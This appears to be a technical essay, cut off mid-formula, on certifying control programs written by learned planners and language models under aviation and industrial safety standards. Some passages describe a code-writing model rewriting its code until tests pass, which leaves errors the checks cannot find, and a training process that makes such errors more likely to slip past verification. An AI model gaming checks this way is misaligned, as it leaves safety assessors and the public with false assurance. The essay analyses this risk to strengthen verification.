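# Certifying control policies generated by learned planners in safety-critical systems

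## Control programs, planners and the separation between them

A control program is software that repeatedly turns measurements of a machine into commands to it, with no person in between. Control programs run in autopilots, the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants and the protection systems of nuclear reactors. A wrong command in these systems can kill people, so an authority has to accept the evidence that a program is safe before anyone may rely on it. For most of the history of this practice, engineers wrote the programs and other engineers examined them. Now a machine-learning system can write the program, compute the numbers inside it, or replace it with a neural network, and the authority still has to decide whether to accept the result.

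### What a control program does

The *plant* is the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a tank or a reactor. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the controller observes to what it commands. It can be a formula, a table or a neural network. A *control program* is a policy expressed as fixed, executable code.

Take an autopilot holding altitude. Stripped to its core, its control law might be

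pitch command = K₁ × (target altitude − altitude) − K₂ × climb rate

where the pitch command is a change from the attitude for level flight, and K₁ and K₂ are constants, or gains. Suppose K₁ is 0.02 degrees per foot and K₂ is 0.1 degrees per foot per second. An aircraft flying level 100 feet too low gets a command of 2 degrees nose-up. Once it is climbing at 10 feet per second with 50 feet to go, the two terms cancel and the command falls to zero, so the climb dies away before the aircraft overshoots. The flight computer repeats this sum many times a second. A real control law adds limits, filters and logic for switching modes, but at heart it is still arithmetic with chosen constants.

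Factories and process plants mostly use programmable logic controllers, rugged industrial computers that read every input, execute the program from top to bottom, set every output, and repeat this loop for years. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main industrial standard for such systems, gives a typical task in its overview of that standard, IEC (2022): when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, a valve should open in 2 seconds. The code for this may be a single line, but the 2 seconds have to cover the sensor, the controller's loop and the travel of the valve, so inspecting the code alone cannot show that the system meets the requirement. Unlike an autopilot, which acts continuously, a shutdown program like this one may run for years before it has to act.

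*Freezing* a policy means fixing every instruction and number in it, keeping that exact version under change control, and letting only that version run. Changing K₁ from 0.02 to 0.03 creates a new version, and the old evidence does not automatically apply to it. *Verification* means showing that the frozen policy meets its stated requirements, for example that the pitch command never exceeds a limit. *Certification* is an authority's acceptance that the evidence for the system is sufficient for its use. A program can pass verification and still fail certification because the requirements are incomplete or the evidence is insufficient for the harm at stake.

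### Who or what writes the policy

A policy's *generator* is whatever produced it. Traditionally, the generator is an engineer, who models the plant in equations, picks the structure of the control law, tunes the gains in simulation and on the real machine, and can explain why each term is there.

Engineers have used numerical optimisers to design control policies for decades. The engineer writes down a model of the plant and a cost function, and the computer finds the policy that minimises the cost. In the textbook case, the plant's state x responds to a command u according to xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, and the cost function sums xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time, which penalises both deviation and effort. The best policy is then u = −Kx. The engineer chooses Q and R, and the computer obtains K, a matrix of gains, by solving an equation. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial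 Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the older airborne collision avoidance standard, TCAS, used an algorithm that people designed around scenarios, and its successor, ACAS X, replaced this with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. So, well before language models existed, assessors had met policies that no person wrote.

In reinforcement learning, a training process repeatedly runs a candidate policy in a simulator, often millions of times, scores what happens with a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected total reward. The designer's intentions enter only through the reward and the simulator, so the policy will meet a requirement missing from both only by luck. The resulting policy is usually a neural network. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, lists proposals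 for neural-network flight control laws for fighters, drones and large aeroplanes, mostly intended to improve flying when the aircraft or its surroundings change.

A language model, a network trained on very large amounts of text and code, can generate code for a logic controller, or a list of actions, from a written description of a plant and a task. The result looks like an engineer's work, including the comments, but the model generates those too, so an assessor can't treat them as a record of why the code was written as it was. The same request, made twice, may produce two different programs.

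A *planner*, such as the optimiser above, is a procedure that works out a policy or a sequence of actions for a given goal. A *learned planner* gets its behaviour from training, as with reinforcement learning and language models. Any of these generators can stay outside the plant, with only its output installed there. This separation makes it possible to certify the output without certifying the generator.

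### What reaches the certifier

A learned planner can output a readable program, table or plan. An assessor can read a program line by line and ask what each line is for. A table pairs situations with commands, and a computer can check every entry even when there are far too many for a person to check. A plan made in advance, such as a sequence of valve operations for starting up a plant, is a list of steps. In each case, the assessor has the complete output before anyone uses it.

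The control program can also be a frozen neural network. The network multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer by layer until it produces a command. Because the weights and arithmetic are fixed, the same input always gives the same output. The network is therefore also a fixed object that an assessor can examine, but it is much harder to read. The FAA gives the example of a network with thousands of weights, none of which anyone can trace to a higher-level requirement. Some of the usual ways of judging a program also stop working. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can exercise every neuron, so 100% code coverage provides almost no information.

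In the remaining arrangement, the planner itself runs in operation and computes a new plan whenever the situation requires one. Schweiger and colleagues describe aircraft planning systems as compiling actions and execution times to reach a higher-level goal, for instance a flight path that saves fuel by adapting speed and altitude as conditions change. Both classical optimisation and learned components can do this. Because the planner computes such a plan during the flight, nobody can examine it beforehand.

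A readable program and a frozen network are fixed before use, but a plan computed in operation is not. A planner with frozen weights is formally a large policy that maps goals and observations to commands. In practice, though, its inputs include every goal and situation it might meet, its computation may run for a varying time, and a language model commonly picks its words partly at random. Freezing the planner therefore does not give the assessor a plan to check, so somebody has to either check each plan as it appears or find reasons to trust the planner.

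The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays static in the operating environment, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing there. The developer of a learned model may collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground and release an update, but each update goes through safety assurance before use. This is impossible for a learning model because every adjustment creates a new version, so the assurance would have to cover the learning itself. Schweiger and colleagues report that NASA flew an F-15 whose control system combined pre-trained networks with networks that kept learning in flight to compensate for structural damage, and that it handled abnormal configurations well. But good behaviour on those flights is no evidence of how the system would behave after a hundred more, when its weights would be different. The FAA regards learning systems as a research topic, and Bezzecchi and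 colleagues note that its first approvals are to cover only static models.

### How much assurance is enough

Authorities set stricter requirements where a failure could do more harm. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failure conditions by severity and sets an allowed average probability per flight hour for each class. Authorities also use five assurance levels, from A, which has the most rigorous objectives, to E, which has none. For software, these levels come from DO-178, the aviation software standard first published in 1982. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the five levels to the standard's 1992 revision.

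| Worst effect of failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ or less, no calculation needed | D |
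| No safety effect | no requirement | E |

The probability is not the only condition. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each potentially fatal failure condition came from dividing up an overall safety target, not from measurement. According to Vertical Magazine's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were roughly four accidents per million flight hours from all causes in the 1970s. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that made four per ten million hours, and the target for all systems together was set at less than one per ten million. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this target was then divided among an assumed 100 or so failure conditions that could kill, giving each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both the tenth and the hundred are round assumptions.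 A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so it isn't practical to confirm that a new system meets the limit by observing it in flight.

Industry uses four safety integrity levels (SILs), which belong to a *safety function* such as opening the valve in time. For a function that waits for a demand, the measure is the chance that it fails when called on. For one in continuous action it is the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives these ranges:

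| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Probability of failure per hour | Risk reduction factor on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure on demand. In an example from the IEC, a hazard would kill one person about every 10 years without a safety function. A SIL 1 function with a factor of 80 reduces this to one death about every 800 years. The pressure-vessel valve requires a factor of 150, which puts it in SIL 2.

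These figures suit parts that wear out but fit software, including learned policies, badly. The FAA's circular distinguishes a *failure*, in which a component stops working as intended, from an *error*, a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. A misplaced minus sign is in the program from the first day and causes harm whenever the right conditions occur, not at random at some hourly rate. The IEC calls the results of such mistakes systematic failures and says their importance was the reason for creating integrity levels. It cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents in which the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so nearly two thirds of the causes were present before the system entered service. For software, then, Level A does not mean that anyone measured the code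 at one failure in a billion hours, because the level mainly sets how hard people must look for mistakes.

### Product and process

Assessors have long relied on examining the product itself. The FAA circular says development errors were traditionally caught through exhaustive testing, direct inspection and other methods that can completely characterise a system's behaviour. Where these methods work, knowing who wrote the program adds nothing. Because the product does not change, a second assessor can also repeat the first one's checks, which nobody can do with an engineer's train of thought. The FAA's roadmap makes companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance, however they created the artefacts. Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), says AI tools may not need their own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

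But the circular reserves those direct methods for simple systems. In an integrated or complex system, engineers may be unable to list all the states or run all the tests. The circular then lets the applicant use *development assurance*, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors during development. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, rejects assessments based only on verifying and testing the finished code. It asks for evidence about the product, the development process as actually carried out, and the competence of the staff, and it holds that its positions still apply to machine learning.

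At least for complex systems, assessors have relied on evidence about the producer as well as the product, in ways that suited human producers. Engineers derive each detailed requirement from a broader one and can explain the step. The FAA says these links break with a learned implementation, because the lowest-level requirements are the trained algorithm. It is also hard to say what staff competence would mean for a training run. EASA's paper states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". It also holds that full, independent verification can make trust in a tool unnecessary, and the two views are compatible only if the verification really is full.

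If the product passes every check, does it still matter what made it? Elementary probability shows where the answer lies:

P(unsafe | passed) = P(passed | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(passed)

If no unsafe policy can ever pass, the first factor on the right is zero and the generator does not affect the result. Real checks rely on incomplete requirements, simplified models of the plant and a limited number of tests, so that factor is above zero, and the generator can affect both it and P(unsafe). Suppose, for illustration, that one generated policy in 100 is unsafe, every safe policy passes, and the checks miss one unsafe policy in 1,000. About one accepted policy in 100,000 is then unsafe. Now suppose that training has made the generator's mistakes more likely to be ones the checks miss, so that half of the unsafe policies pass. About one accepted policy in 200 is then unsafe, even though the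 generator makes no more mistakes than before and the assessor runs the same checks.

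## Choosing between checking the output and trusting the generator

Engineers had to choose between checking an output and trusting its producer with ordinary software tools long before they faced that choice with learned planners. Mistakes in a compiler, a code generator or a test program can end up in an aircraft. Section 12.2 of DO-178C, the 2011 revision of the aviation software standard, defines when a project needs evidence about a tool itself. A companion document, DO-330, lists what that evidence must cover. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the two as a method of tool qualification, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists the same documents.

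### The rule, and why nobody qualifies the compiler

*Tool qualification* means producing evidence that engineers can trust a tool without fully checking its output. Under section 12.2, a tool needs qualification when it both eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires and produces output that nobody verifies. A code generator automates a required activity, writing the source code. But according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), it needs no qualification if someone verifies the code independently of the generator. The Forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish these standards, and its papers are informational, not official policy.

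The familiar case is the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, so a bug in it could corrupt every program it compiles. Yet typical aerospace projects don't qualify the compiler, the Forum notes, because the system and software tests run the compiled program and so verify the compiler's output. If a mistranslation changes any behaviour that the tests cover, a test fails.

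Frédéric Pothon, a consultant who trains engineers in these standards, explains in *Dissimilar tools* (2015) that most tool errors never threaten safety. If a code generator crashes, there is no program to install, and if it writes broken syntax, the compiler rejects the file. An error is dangerous when it makes the code disagree with the generator's input and no later step catches it. The probability of such an error is the chance that an unsafe policy passes in the previous section's formula. Engineers can reasonably assume that a compiler's bugs are unrelated to the tests a project runs. That assumption fails for a language model that rewrites its code until the tests pass, because the rewriting removes the errors those tests can find and leaves the rest.

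*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) nevertheless applies the precedent to language models, arguing that safety-critical industries already accept tools with uncertified internals if qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. It proposes an assistant that helps engineers keep their design records. The same rule would cover a tool that writes flight code, but that tool's outputs would need far more verification.

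### Three criteria and five levels

Where a tool does need qualification, the effort depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the level of the software. DO-178C has three criteria for the first and combines them with the second to give a *tool qualification level*, or TQL. The FAA circular gives the combinations:

| Criterion | Possible effect of a tool error | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
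|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inserts an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Misses an error, and the team has used the tool's result to drop some other activity | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Misses an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that checks source code against a coding standard falls under criterion 3. A proof tool also falls under criterion 3 if the team claims only what the tool directly verified, but it falls under criterion 2 if the team uses the proof as a reason to skip certain tests. Pothon explains in *DO-330/ED-215* (2013) that DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and that under criterion 2 the team removes one of them.

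A TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. TQL-5 requires no evidence about the tool's development. The user specifies what the tool has to do, installs it, and shows that it meets the specification. At TQL-1, the developers also have to document and verify the tool's requirements, design and code, much as they would for airborne software.

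Companies do qualify conventional generators. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports that Thales qualified one at TQL-2. The generator turns a structured XML file into source code for a level B avionics system. Qualifying a generator reduces later checking. AdaCore, which sells development tools, says in its *Code Generation Whitepaper* that a team using a generator qualified at TQL-1 no longer has to review and test the source code as a separate artefact.

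### A learned model that writes level A code

A language model might receive detailed requirements, called *low-level requirements*, for the altitude-hold function and write the source code in C. One of them might be that the pitch command never exceeds 10 degrees nose-up. If a failure of the function would be catastrophic, the software is level A. The model can insert errors into airborne software, so it falls under criterion 1. If the team wants to install the model's code without verifying it, the model has to be qualified to TQL-1.

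Before an ordinary code generator can be trusted, its developer must write down every rule by which it translates its input into code. In the form Pothon gives, each rule specifies the exact code sequence that the generator shall produce for a given design element. The developer verifies that the rules are right, then tests that the generator follows them, including its responses to abnormal input. A language model contains no such list of rules. Its developers can write down what they want it to do, but they cannot identify the part of the network that translates a limit on the pitch command, or show that the same part will handle the next limit.

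Tests also provide much weaker evidence when the generator is a language model. If an ordinary generator translates one addition correctly, it will probably translate others of the same kind correctly, because the same few lines of its code handle them all. A language model may produce different code if someone renames a variable or swaps the order of two requirements. Turning off its random sampling makes the output repeatable for an identical input, but similar inputs may still produce different code. Structural coverage, the usual measure of how much of a tool the tests have reached, is as uninformative here as it is for a neural-network policy.

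The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) confirms that the tools used to make a tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. Any that could introduce an error into the resulting tool's output need the same qualification level as that tool. For a language model, this would put the training software at TQL-1, and probably also the programs that filtered the training data and scored the answers. Qualification covers one version of a tool for use on one system, so a retrained model would need a new analysis of what had changed, which is hard when training has changed billions of weights at once.

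None of this is a formal ban. DO-330 lets an applicant propose other methods, such as a record of successful service, but a supplier that replaces its model every few months restarts that record each time. Qt's *Axivion for AI-Powered Workflows* states that current generative models cannot meet the qualification requirements. Qt has an interest in that conclusion because it sells an AI-free analysis tool, but the requirements for TQL-1 support the conclusion.

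So the team has to verify the code. DO-178C groups the objectives for source code in one table, and Pothon goes through them:

| Objective | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Compliance with low-level requirements | The code does what the requirements state and contains no undocumented function |
| Compliance with the architecture | Data and control pass between components as designed |
| Verifiability | The code follows the project's rules for keeping it testable |
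| Conformance to standards | The code obeys the coding standard |
| Traceability | Every low-level requirement has code that implements it |
| Accuracy and consistency | Among other things, arithmetic, memory use and worst-case running time are acceptable |

Some of these checks are no harder than usual. For example, a coding-standard checker works the same way whoever wrote the code. Traceability is harder to check. An ordinary generator records what it did in a log file, which reviewers can read. A language model's log, like its comments, would only be more generated text, so reviewers have to trace the code themselves. Misleading comments are a risk when a tired reviewer relies on them to understand code that no colleague can explain, although Pothon counts them among the harmless tool errors because they don't affect what the program does.

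*Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes a framework in which fine-tuned language models generate the requirements too, both high-level and low-level. If one model misreads the function and writes both a requirement and its code, the code can comply with the requirement even though both are wrong. Someone therefore has to verify the requirements independently as well, or the first row of the table loses its value.

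The team also loses *certification credit* for testing, which is the authority's acceptance that a piece of work has met an objective. Pothon explains that a team with a qualified generator may be able to claim credit for the tests based on low-level requirements, because equivalent tests were run on representative inputs during the qualification. Those tests are run once and count for many versions of the software. If the generator is unqualified, the team has to meet the testing objectives in full for the software itself, even when it has verified all the source code. A language model may write a new version of the altitude-hold code in a minute, but its speed does not shorten the reviews and tests that the team still has to do.

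### Checking one tool with another

The team doesn't have to do all this verification by hand, because DO-330 allows a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. This can save a lot of work. In Pothon's main example, an unqualified generator writes level A code, and a second generator and a comparison program check it. These two checking tools cannot insert an error into the aircraft's software, since only the first generator's code goes there. They therefore need only TQL-5, whereas the first generator would have needed TQL-1 if its output had not been checked.

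DO-330 requires the qualified tool to cover the objectives that the team claims it covers and to run in the right configuration. The unqualified tool must not be able to interfere with it, for instance by altering its files. The two tools also must not share a mistake. To prevent this, DO-330 suggests having separate people develop them separately, or using a different technical approach, which it compares to checking an algebraic answer by a second method. Pothon adds that the tools cannot share libraries, and that even writing both in the same programming language may be a problem because they would then depend on the same compiler.

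These conditions suit a learned generator paired with a conventional checker, since a hand-written analyser and a trained network have little in common. Two language models that learned from much the same public code may share misconceptions, even if different companies or separate teams developed them. A second model that reviews the first one's code can still find real bugs, but it gets no certification credit while it remains unqualified. Adding more unqualified reviewers does not change this, since, as Pothon writes, "n x 0 = 0 for any n".

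A team could instead try to qualify the reviewing model. This would require only TQL-5, which treats the tool as a black box, so the model's unreadable weights are no formal obstacle. But the team would have to support the claim that the model detects every error of the stated kinds in any input the project allows. Passing a set of tests is weak evidence for that claim, because the model may respond differently to two nearly identical programs.

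Even a conventional checker is harder to build than Pothon's example may suggest. Showing that two generators produce equivalent code does not by itself show that the code meets its requirements or contains nothing extra. The checker's own requirements may also be more complicated than the generator's. Pothon reports success mainly with simple outputs, such as configuration files and databases, where engineers can define the full content in advance. Checking source code generated from a functional design usually takes several tools and human review. This is a reason for an assessor to want a learned policy in a simple form, such as a table of gains. A small program can completely check the table's fixed layout, although that check cannot establish whether the gains are any good.

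Pothon wrote in his own name after the Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the subject but could not agree on a paper. The Forum later agreed with him on one point in *FTP1018 DO-330/ED-215 Section 11.5 Dissimilar Tools* (2017): using two different tools is not a substitute for qualification, but can change which tools need it and at what level. Each applicant still has to settle the extent of that change with the authority.

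### Tool classes in industry

The industrial standard IEC 61508 covers software tools in its third part. A presentation from the testing company UL Solutions, *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), describes three classes of tool. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can contribute to the executable code. T2 tools, such as static analysers, support testing or verification and can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as optimising compilers, produce something that can contribute to the executable code. A language model that writes code for a logic controller is therefore T3. A text editor also seems to be T3 if it includes a language model that completes the programmer's lines.

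The user of a T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and each new version needs qualification. A language model's documentation may describe its interface and benchmark results, but it hardly specifies which code the model will write, so there is little for the model to conform to. Unlike DO-178C, the current edition sets the same duties at every safety integrity level. EL-Sayed counts this as a deficiency, along with the lack of a required analysis of the risks from tool errors.

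A scheme for the third edition, as he presented it in November 2024, would set a required level of confidence from 1 to 4, based partly on how well the user can detect the tool's errors. For a tool that can introduce errors, at the highest safety impact, the required level is 4 if the user has no means of detection. It falls to 3 if the user detects errors in data derived from the tool's output, and to 1 if the user detects them in the output itself. Level 4 strongly recommends evidence about the tool's internal design and module tests, which no language model could supply in the usual form, while level 1 strongly recommends little more than a usage plan and user documentation. The scheme thus reaches much the same conclusion as section 12.2, and it explicitly lowers the required level when the user checks the output directly.

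### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists reached a similar arrangement in the 1990s while looking for a way to run programs from untrusted sources. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) let an operating system accept such a program if it came with a formal proof that it obeyed the system's rules. Necula set out the theory in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He argued that a digital signature shows only who made a program, and that trusted people and their compilers make mistakes too.

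The receiver first publishes a *safety policy*, which lists the permitted operations with their conditions and states what will be true when the program starts and what must be true when it returns. The receiver then computes a *verification condition* from the program, a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the policy. The producer computes the same formula and proves it, which is the hard part. The receiver only has to check that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic, which a short and simple program can do.

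The computation works backwards from the end of the program. Here is a small example, much simpler than Necula's own. The code reads: if u > 10, set u to 10; then return u. The policy requires u ≤ 10 on return. Going back through both branches gives, for every u,

(u > 10 → 10 ≤ 10) and (not u > 10 → u ≤ 10)

Both halves are true, so a proof exists. If the generator had assigned 12 instead of 10, the first half would be u > 10 → 12 ≤ 10, which is false when u is 11. A sound logic has no proof of this, regardless of the generator's comments. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the program is still safe.

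For each loop, the producer also supplies an *invariant*, a statement that should hold each time round the loop. The verification condition includes the claims that the invariant holds at the start and stays true. A wrong invariant can make the proof fail but can't make an unsafe program pass. A learned model could therefore write the program, the invariants and the proof without anyone needing to trust any of them.

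The proof guarantees only what the safety policy requires. In Necula's case study, a hand-optimised routine adds up the numbers in a list, and the policy requires it to read only permitted memory and return an integer. A routine that always returned zero would pass. The theorem also guarantees the right final state only if the program finishes. A proof of this kind would not show that a shutdown program opens a valve within its 2-second deadline.

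### Translation validation

Proof-carrying code requires the producer to supply a proof. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each output instead, without changing the producer. They were working on compilers, which are extremely hard to prove correct. Any revision also means redoing the proof, so engineers become reluctant to improve the compiler. Under their method, each run of the compiler is followed by a proof that the output implements the input. The method doesn't depend on how the compiler produced the output, so if it were applied to a learned generator, retraining the model would not require changing the checker.

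An analyser looks for a proof that the source program and the translated program correspond. If it finds one, it writes out the proof for a separate checker to confirm. If it fails, it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently. The analyser can be large and complex because a mistake in it should show up as a bad proof. Final approval depends only on the checker, which Pnueli and colleagues made so simple that a person could almost verify it by reading it.

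Their example is a program that reads a number, counts down to one and then reads the next, so that it might output 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. It starts in SIGNAL, a language that describes each count as a single step. The compiled C program takes several instructions per step and keeps extra variables. Halfway through a step, its values match nothing in the original, but at one point in each pass through the loop they do. The validator uses a *mapping* to pick out the moments and variables that count. It then shows that whatever the C program does, the mapped sequence is one that the original could have produced:

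mapped behaviours of the C program ⊆ observable behaviours of the original

The direction matters, because the translation may do less than the original allows but never anything outside it.

The assessor also has to fix the mapping or restrict it tightly, because a bad mapping, unlike a bad invariant, can make a bad program pass. The definition lets a mapping treat a variable as absent at a given moment, and lets the original program idle with all its variables absent. Under the definition alone, a mapping that marks every variable absent at all times would make any C program with the same visible variables pass. This caused no problem in 1998 because the compiler always produced code in a known pattern with a natural point of comparison. A learned generator follows no fixed pattern, and developers may be tempted to ask it for the mapping along with the code.

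Pnueli and colleagues presented translation validation as fully automatic and contrasted it with proof-carrying code, in which they said people generate the verification condition by hand. This seems a little unfair to Necula, whose verification conditions are generated automatically once the invariants are in place. For learned generators, the more important difference is what each method compares the program with. Translation validation needs a source program with an exact meaning, which a request in English lacks, so somebody first has to write a formal specification to validate the program against.

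### What the checker needs

A trusted checker first needs the exact artefact that will run. Necula's method checks machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. A check on C source does not cover compilation, so testing has to catch any errors the compiler introduces.

It also needs an accurate account of what each instruction does. The proof above, for the program that limits u to 10, treats u as an ordinary number, for which "not greater than 10" means "at most 10". Floating-point arithmetic, which most flight computers use, has a special value called not-a-number, the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. The comparison u > 10 is false for this value, so the program would return it unchanged, and the limit would fail although the proof is valid. Necula mentions a similar simplification in his case study, which ignores overflow in addition. An assessor would have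 to remove such simplifications before relying on the result. A generator that searches over huge numbers of candidate programs has more chances than a human programmer to produce one that is correct only in the simplified arithmetic.

The generator can supply proofs and invariants because the checker checks them, but someone else has to supply the requirement, the meaning of the instructions and any mapping, which the checker assumes are correct. The checker is also a tool under DO-178C. It needs TQL-5 if the team claims credit only for what the checker verified. For level A software, it needs TQL-4 if the team wants to use the proofs to justify dropping tests.

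The requirement is the largest input needed to check a control policy. A checker can determine from the code alone whether the pitch command ever exceeds 10 degrees. To check that the aircraft never descends more than 200 feet below its target altitude, someone also has to supply a mathematical model of how the aircraft responds.

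## Stating the requirement and the model of the plant

Engineers usually derive the requirement for a control policy from an analysis of what could go wrong.

### From a hazard to a requirement

In a *functional hazard analysis*, engineers list what the system has to do, ask how each function could fail, and rate the severity of the worst effect. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives an illustrative analysis for an automated landing. An erroneous pitch angle is catastrophic, with an allowed probability of 10⁻⁹ per approach. Failing to detect the runway is only major, and the limit is 10⁻⁴.

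The rating sets the assurance level, but nobody can check a program against the words "erroneous pitch angle". Engineers still have to decide how large an error is too large, when the limit applies and how the aircraft responds to commands. A checkable requirement therefore has three parts. The *property* is what must hold, in measurable terms. The *operational domain* is the range of conditions in which the policy is approved to act. The *assumptions* describe how the plant behaves, including its sensors, its valves or engines, and any people who carry out the commands. Together they form one statement:

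if the conditions are in the domain and the plant behaves as assumed, then the property holds

This statement covers only the domain, so someone has to make sure that the policy isn't used outside it. Durand and colleagues ask for a domain that is complete and correct, meaning an exhaustive list of conditions, such as weather, time of day and runway type, with their expected proportions. The proportions matter when the requirement is a probability. Suppose a network misses the runway in one foggy approach out of 100 and never in clear weather. It just meets the limit of 10⁻⁴ if 1% of approaches are foggy, but exceeds it by a factor of ten if 10% are. For a property that must always hold, only the boundaries of the domain matter.

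### A tank that must not overflow

One example is a water tank that fills through a valve. The hazard is overflow, and the required property is that the level never exceeds 9 m. The engineers assume that the level rises at 0.2 m/s while the valve is open and falls while it is closed. The valve takes 2 seconds to close and is treated as fully open until it has closed. The controller samples the level every second, reads it exactly and acts on it at once. The domain requires the level to be no higher than 8 m when control starts.

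The controller must order the valve to close at 8.4 m. In the worst case, the level is a hair below that threshold when the controller takes a sample:

| Time | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | just under 8.4 m | The controller leaves the valve open |
| 1 s | just under 8.6 m | The controller orders the valve to close |
| 3 s | just under 9.0 m | The valve is closed and the level starts to fall |

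The level can thus rise for 3 seconds after passing the threshold. At 0.2 m per second, that is a rise of 0.6 m, so a threshold of 8.4 m keeps the level within the 9 m limit. With a threshold of 8.5 m, the level could reach almost 9.1 m.

The result is only as reliable as the assumptions. If the water can rise at 0.3 m/s, the threshold has to be 8.1 m, and a program that closes at 8.4 m lets the level reach almost 9.3 m. If the sensor can read 5 cm too low, the threshold has to drop by 5 cm. An engineer may choose 8 m to allow for such errors, but an optimiser rewarded for keeping the tank full will tend to settle on 8.4 m, the highest threshold that its plant model allows. Then even a rise of 0.21 m/s breaks the limit. How the policy was generated therefore matters, because a policy with no spare margin depends more heavily on the accuracy of the model.

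### Requirements for a trained policy

In a conventional project, an engineer turns the 9 m limit into a low-level requirement that the software must order the valve to close when the reading is 8.4 m or more. A programmer then writes the line of code that does this. Reviewers can trace the line back to the requirement, and the requirement to the overflow it is meant to prevent. Someone who asks why the threshold is 8.4 m may discover that the valve is slower than the engineer thought.

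A neural network trained on the same tank may also close the valve at about 8.4 m, but nobody wrote that requirement and no single weight holds the number, so tracing cannot continue inside the network. Durand and colleagues add that the input determines which parameters are active, and that the intermediate results may have no meaning a person can name. Tracing normally also shows that a program contains no code beyond what its requirements call for, but it cannot show this for a neural network.

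One proposal is to treat the network as a black box and judge its performance over the whole operational domain. The system-level requirement must then cover what several layers of requirements used to cover. If it is wrong, reviewers have no lower layer where they might notice the error.

An assessor can still derive an intermediate condition and apply it to the network's output. For the tank, every reading of 8.4 m or more must produce a command to close. This turns a requirement about water into one about commands, which is much easier to check, though it doesn't explain how the network reaches its decision. The most thorough public example of this approach comes from aviation.

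### How an optimiser produced the ACAS X tables

Airborne collision avoidance is the last layer of protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. TCAS applies hand-written rules to straight-line projections of each aircraft's path. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that changing one rule could affect collision risk and the number of nuisance alerts in ways that were hard to predict. For ACAS X, engineers let a computer work out the decisions. Both systems are now international standards.

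Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how this works. The engineers supply a probabilistic model of how the aircraft may move and a set of costs. A near collision has a large cost. An advisory to the pilot, such as "climb", has a small one, and reversing or strengthening an advisory also costs something. *Dynamic programming* then finds the advisory with the lowest expected cost in every state, working backwards from the moment of possible collision. von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write the calculation for an early version as

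Tₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[ min over a′ of Tₜ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

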